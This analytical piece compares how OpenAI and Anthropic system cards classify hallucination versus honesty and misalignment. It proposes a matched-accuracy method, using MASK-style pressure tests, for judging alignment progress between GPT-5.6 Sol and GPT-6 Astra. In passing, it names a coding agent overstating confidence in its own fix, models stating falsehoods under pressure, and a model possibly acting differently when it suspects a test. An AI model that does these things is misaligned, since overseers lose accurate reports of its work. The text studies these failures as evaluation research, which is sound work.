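OpenAI's boundary between hallucination and misalignment is less clear when Astra works as a coding agent, because the card lists "overstating confidence" there as an example of low-severity misalignment. A coding agent's overconfidence in a fix therefore falls under alignment, while a chatbot's overconfidence about a doubtful date falls under hallucinations. The distinction makes some sense, since a coding agent is reporting on its own work, but the same tendency to overclaim could cause both errors.

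Anthropic, by contrast, puts factual questions and false premises in a chapter called "Honesty" in two of its system cards, one of which also has a section on "multilingual factual honesty". The card for Mythos Preview goes further and covers honesty and hallucinations within the alignment assessment, according to *Section 4a*, another page of the independent summary. The card's definition of honesty includes calibration and not guessing when confidence is low, so a confident guess counts against the model even if it doesn't believe otherwise.

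Anthropic's approach keeps related failures together, but it can make a gain in knowledge look like a gain in honesty. A net score (correct answers minus wrong ones) improves when a model learns more facts, even if it guesses just as often when it lacks the answer. OpenAI's approach avoids that problem, but a reader could miss that a fall in hallucinations came mainly from a change in when the model abstains. Reporting accuracy beside the conditional rate would reduce both problems.

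### A comparison at matched accuracy

A better test of alignment progress would compare an old and a new model with about the same amount of knowledge. To match them, the tester would first make both answer every question, because abstentions can hide a model's knowledge, and then choose a set of questions on which they are equally accurate. The best match for a larger old model might be a smaller new one.

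Both models would then answer the set again, under identical instructions that allow them to abstain. The tester would compare how often each still gives a wrong answer on the questions both had missed. Comparing their errors at equal numbers of attempted answers would show whether the newer model is better at judging its answers or only abstains more often.

The next step is to measure honesty under pressure with private MASK-style examples, using only claims on which both models have a consistent belief. If the conditional rate falls but honesty under pressure stays the same, the newer model has probably learned little beyond when to decline factual questions. If honesty improves but the conditional rate doesn't, the newer model contradicts its beliefs less often under pressure but still guesses where it has none. An improvement in both would be evidence of a broader change in disposition,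 especially if the model also admitted missing tools and files more often.

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are fairly close to a matched pair. On AA-Omniscience, Astra was only slightly more accurate but guessed far less, and it did much better on the broken search tool. Wider knowledge can't explain much of either change. The results don't show how much Astra's better judgment contributed, or whether it would behave the same way if it didn't identify the task as a possible test. Running both models on private MASK examples would show whether Astra is also more honest when given a reason to say something false.
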